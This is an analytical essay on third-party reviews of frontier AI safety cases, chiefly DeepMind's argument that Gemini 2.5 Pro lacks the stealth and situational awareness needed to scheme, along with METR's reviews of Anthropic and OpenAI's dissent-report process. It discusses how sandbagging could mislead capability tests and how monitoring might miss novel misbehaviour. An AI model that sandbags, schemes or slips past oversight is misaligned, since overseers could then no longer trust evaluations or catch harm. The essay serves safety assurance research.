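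The Knight Capital example is weaker than the reviewers suggest, because the $460 million loss is less than half of their own threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike failure exceeds that threshold, but DeepMind might not accept where the reviewers set it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at DeepMind, 2025) defines severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and leaves society to decide exactly where that begins. DeepMind could reply that the CrowdStrike failure, though very expensive, did not significantly harm humanity. It would then have to tell readers that its safety case does not cover disasters of that size, which many of them would probably want covered.

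DeepMind could also object that both incidents were accidents, while its argument is about deliberate sabotage. But the premise as worded is about what people can cause, whatever they intend. An accident shows how much damage a single approved change can do, and a deliberate change could do at least as much.

A better defence would be that DeepMind's controls differ from those at other companies. One failure at CrowdStrike refutes a general claim about default oversight, but not a claim about one company's specific controls. DeepMind would then need to describe its controls and show that they work, which the reviewers had already asked it to do.

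Finding the counterexamples required only a clearly written premise and someone willing to ask whether it was true. It did not require access to DeepMind or new experiments. The same applied to dividing distance by closing speed for ϕ3.

### A top claim wider than its support

At the top of its diagram, DeepMind claimed that a model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Most of its paper covers only severe harm through scheming by a model that the company uses internally. DeepMind was also more cautious in the abstract, where it called models that fail the tests "almost certainly incapable" of such harm.

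DeepMind apparently chose the wider wording deliberately. The reviewers understood that it did so because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The claim therefore depends much more on oversight than on the tests. Even a model with no stealth or situational awareness might write bad code that a human reviewer approves. The reviewers concluded that the model could still cause severe harm in some ways even if DeepMind's tests were entirely correct about what it could not do.

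DeepMind could narrow the top claim to scheming, as the reviewers suggested, or add arguments about other causes of harm. Narrowing is quicker, but something else must then cover ordinary mistakes, human misuse, and combinations of misuse and misalignment. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had meant to include these harms.

They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people rely on. The same test results would have to support very different decisions in the two cases.

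#### Lacking one ability or both

In the second premise, DeepMind claimed only that the model lacks at least one of stealth and situational awareness, which is enough if severe harm requires both. The reviewers objected that a model with just one might be dangerous, and recommended that DeepMind show that the model lacks both.

A reader's confidence depends heavily on whether the claim is that the model lacks at least one of stealth and situational awareness, or that it lacks both. Suppose, for illustration, that the tests make a reader 80% confident that the model lacks stealth and 80% confident that it lacks situational awareness, and that the two judgements are independent. The reader should then be 96% confident that it lacks at least one, but only 64% confident that it lacks both.

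Even the 96% may be too high, because one fault could spoil both groups of tests. If the model were sandbagging, its low scores for stealth and awareness would both be misleading. If the two judgements were always right or wrong together, the reader's confidence that the model lacks at least one of the abilities would be only 80%.

The reviewers objected partly to the argument's form, because the guidance they used discourages "or" arguments in general. That alone would be a poor reason to reject the argument. Their doubt about the first premise is a stronger reason. If severe harm can happen without either ability, as in the case of the bad code, then even proof that the model lacks both would not support the top claim as DeepMind worded it.

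### Eighteen defeaters, nine of them DeepMind's

The reviewers published a list of defeaters and noted which ones DeepMind had already raised. The table sorts the first 18 by subject.

| What the defeater questions | Number | Already raised by DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the top claim matches the argument | 1 | 0 |
| Whether severe harm requires both abilities at the stated levels | 5 | 0 |
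| Whether oversight works, and works as well on AI as on people | 6 | 5 |
| Whether the tests measure the abilities that matter | 3 | 2 |
| Whether the results and pass marks are reliable | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 9 |

Fifteen of the 18 defeaters could be true even if DeepMind had run and scored every test correctly. A review that only checked the results would have missed these 15.

DeepMind had found half of these doubts itself, including most of those about oversight and testing. It had raised none of the six about the scope of the top claim and the theory that severe harm needs both abilities. Those six concern the first steps of the argument, and if they are right, much of the testing further down matters less. The reviewers therefore contributed most by questioning the part of the argument that DeepMind had apparently taken for granted.

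The number of defeaters is not very important. Some of them overlap, such as two about information the surrounding system might give the model, and a different team could have merged these or split others.

DeepMind deserves credit for publishing defeaters to its own safety case. It described them as important but expected the case to hold in the near future anyway. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind had accepted them as residual risks, and objected that it had neither estimated those risks nor explained why they were acceptable. Under Assurance 2.0, the top claim would stay unsupported until it did both.

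### The three counter-cases

The first counter-case was that the test results could not establish that the model lacked the two abilities, given the doubts about sandbagging, narrow tests and the untested parts of the system. The second was that DeepMind relied too much on human oversight. DeepMind had not described that oversight in practical terms, and it had compared AI systems with employees without accounting for how fast AI systems work, how much they produce, and how many copies might make the same mistake at once.

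In the third, the reviewers argued that no developer could justify deploying a potentially very harmful system by testing the product alone. They noted that developers in aviation, nuclear power and medicine must also show that their organisation and working methods are sound. This standard is reasonable, but it would apply to any case built on capability tests, so it reveals little about the strengths and faults of this one.

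None of the counter-cases shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, only that the argument for its safety had gaps.

### How much the review proves

The reviewers' findings on relevance are convincing because a reader can check most of them, for example by comparing the top claim with the argument beneath it or looking up what happened at CrowdStrike. The grades of "moderate" and "weak" are harder to check because they depend on the judgement of the two people who assigned them.

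Those two people found the exercise valuable because it forced them to examine the evidence from different angles, but they said its outputs were "not directly useful" and recommended it only if time permits. Even so, the review's main conclusions include the finding that the tests provide weak confirmation. The team could probably have reached that finding without formal grading, by asking how well the tasks represent real use.

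It is less clear how much the structured method contributed overall. The team later found that their notes from the first reading, when combined, already contained many of the concerns they raised afterwards. It had also been clear from the start that the case was incomplete. Reviewers with more experience of AI, testing and safety assurance had spotted more of the problems.

This suggests that choosing experienced reviewers may matter more than the procedure they follow. But the first reading was not a fair test of working without a method, because the whole team had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before and knew what to look for. The structured work also turned vague doubts into specific objections that DeepMind could answer.

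The structured stage also lost some doubts. Four significant points from the first reading received no further development:

- DeepMind examined whether the model could scheme, not whether it was inclined to.
- It treated the ability to scheme as something a model either has or lacks, when a model might have it in part.
- A model does not need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
- DeepMind presented an argument about inability but relied on human oversight, which belongs to an argument about control.

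The last point might have belonged near the top of the list, because it affects what evidence the case needs. Unlike an argument from inability, which should hold however weak the oversight is, an argument from control needs evidence that the oversight works. The reviewers caught the omission by going back to their original notes, an easy check that other teams could copy.

There is no outcome to score the review against. If Gemini 2.5 Pro never causes severe harm, DeepMind's conclusion may have been right even though its argument was weak. No second team reviewed the same case, so nobody knows what these reviewers missed. They wrote that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind. If so, they might well have rejected any developer's case, and readers cannot tell from their verdict whether this model was riskier than others.

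#### Missing work or missing documents

Several of the criticisms concern documents that DeepMind did not publish, such as a hazard analysis and a description of the deployed system. The reviewers acknowledged that these documents might exist, but without access they could not tell whether DeepMind had skipped the work or kept it private.

The reviewers were also unsure what the safety case was for. DeepMind cited it in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public summary of the model's tests and limits, which suggests it played some part in the release. Yet DeepMind's wider safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers applied the standards for a real deployment decision. If the case was only a research exercise, the missing documents are much less serious, but the mismatch between the claim and the evidence is still a fault because other developers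 might copy the argument.

The reviewers do not report a response from DeepMind to the draft in their main text, so readers cannot see how it would answer the objections. A one-sentence definition of severe harm from DeepMind might have resolved the dispute over CrowdStrike.

The review also came too late to affect the decision. DeepMind had expected its case to cover immediate successors to the model for about four months, but the review appeared eleven months after the paper. The review took three months of work, which would have used up most of that period even if it had started on the day of publication. The reviewers noted that developers keep trying to improve planning and awareness of context because these make models more useful, so evidence that a model lacks them goes out of date quickly.

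Reviews can be faster when the developer takes part. The reviewers wrote that, with closer contact with the developer, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before spending more time on it. They would then have avoided grading tests whose relevance they already doubted.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The nearest earlier work the reviewers knew of was by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR reviewed two reports in which the AI company Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. It reviewed the pilot report from summer 2025 in October of that year, and the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026.

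METR worked more closely with the developer than the DeepMind reviewers could. A reviewer with only a published paper can judge whether the paper supports its conclusion. Being able to question the staff and see unpublished material also lets a reviewer judge whether the conclusion is likely to be right. In its October 2025 review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but had doubts about parts of the argument and evidence.

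The two kinds of review can therefore reach different verdicts without contradicting each other. METR's agreement doesn't show that Anthropic's written argument was sound, and the objections to DeepMind's argument don't show that its model was unsafe. Closer contact can also bias a review, because a reviewer who depends on a company for access has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Both teams published their reviews, which lets others look for signs of bias.

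### Using a safety case from another company

Companies that build products on a frontier model also need to know whether it is safe for their purpose. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried reusing DeepMind's safety case to answer this question. Their example is a hypothetical robotics company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots working alongside people. RobotCorp would use DeepMind's argument as one component of its own safety case.

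The oversight part of the argument did not carry over, because DeepMind had reasoned from the oversight of its own deployment and RobotCorp's engineers would be checking different work under different conditions. Barrett and colleagues withdrew that part and developed a separate argument about overseeing code. They also raised challenges about timing, including one about code already in robots that RobotCorp has shipped. Switching off the agent would not remove its code from those robots, so even if it is true that RobotCorp can shut the agent down quickly, that would not be enough to protect the people near them.

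RobotCorp is fictional, so the study shows only that people could apply the method to an example. The study also notes that real frontier developers do not currently supply customers with safety cases of this kind. A customer who wants to check whether the developer's tests are relevant to a new use therefore has little information to work from.

The same study suggests asking the decision-maker to show that they understand the argument by explaining it, reasoning with it, predicting what the system will do, challenging the argument and revising it when something changes. Barrett and colleagues proposed this partly because AI can now write documents that look coherent even if nobody involved understands them. They designed tests of understanding but have not yet tried them on decision-makers.

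### OpenAI's dissent reports

OpenAI published guidelines on 28 September 2026 for deciding whether to start or continue a major training run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants would be hard.

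OpenAI's training safety guidelines in effect require a search for defeaters, though under another name. According to Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, someone from another team must write a "dissent report" on each safety case. This person looks for holes in the argument and independently assesses the risk, and the team responsible for the training must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when they came out.

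Using a dissenter is stronger than asking a team to review its own work, because the dissenter does not have to defend the argument, the team cannot ignore the objections, and someone with the power to stop the run sees both sides. OpenAI also wants auditors to have enough access to check the safety case, and plans to pause affected training if a new problem might invalidate the case.

Whether a dissenter would catch an irrelevant claim depends on what they look for. Bu mentions no requirement to write out each inference or to settle doubts about relevance first. OpenAI's guidelines, for example, call for monitoring that reliably catches known kinds of misaligned behaviour, and for an automatic pause if staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time. A team could meet both requirements and still get no alert if a model misbehaved in a new way. A good dissenter would ask what evidence covers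 that possibility, and not only check whether staff had answered the alerts on time.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's approach more broadly, from training to public release. It is organised around safeguards at each stage, such as isolating models during research and monitoring them in use, followed by the response to incidents. None of its headings concerns challenges to the safety argument, so the September guidelines better show how OpenAI expects people to look for reasons to doubt that argument.

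A dissent report also depends on its author feeling free to disagree. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to its oversight bodies. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead the company's safety case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and to work with outside experts as they had before. Their account is one side of an employment dispute and does not show that anyone has softened a dissent report. But if colleagues are afraid, the person assigned to write one may prefer to raise uncontroversial doubts.

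Outside reviewers could raise the awkward doubts instead, if they see enough of the developer's work. In November 2026, OpenAI invited METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations to assess its work from inside the company. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo expected six evaluators to spend four months there. By early December, Apollo's head of research had complained that OpenAI had limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. If Apollo is right, its evaluators could confirm every claim about that part of the training and still not know whether the finished model is safe.
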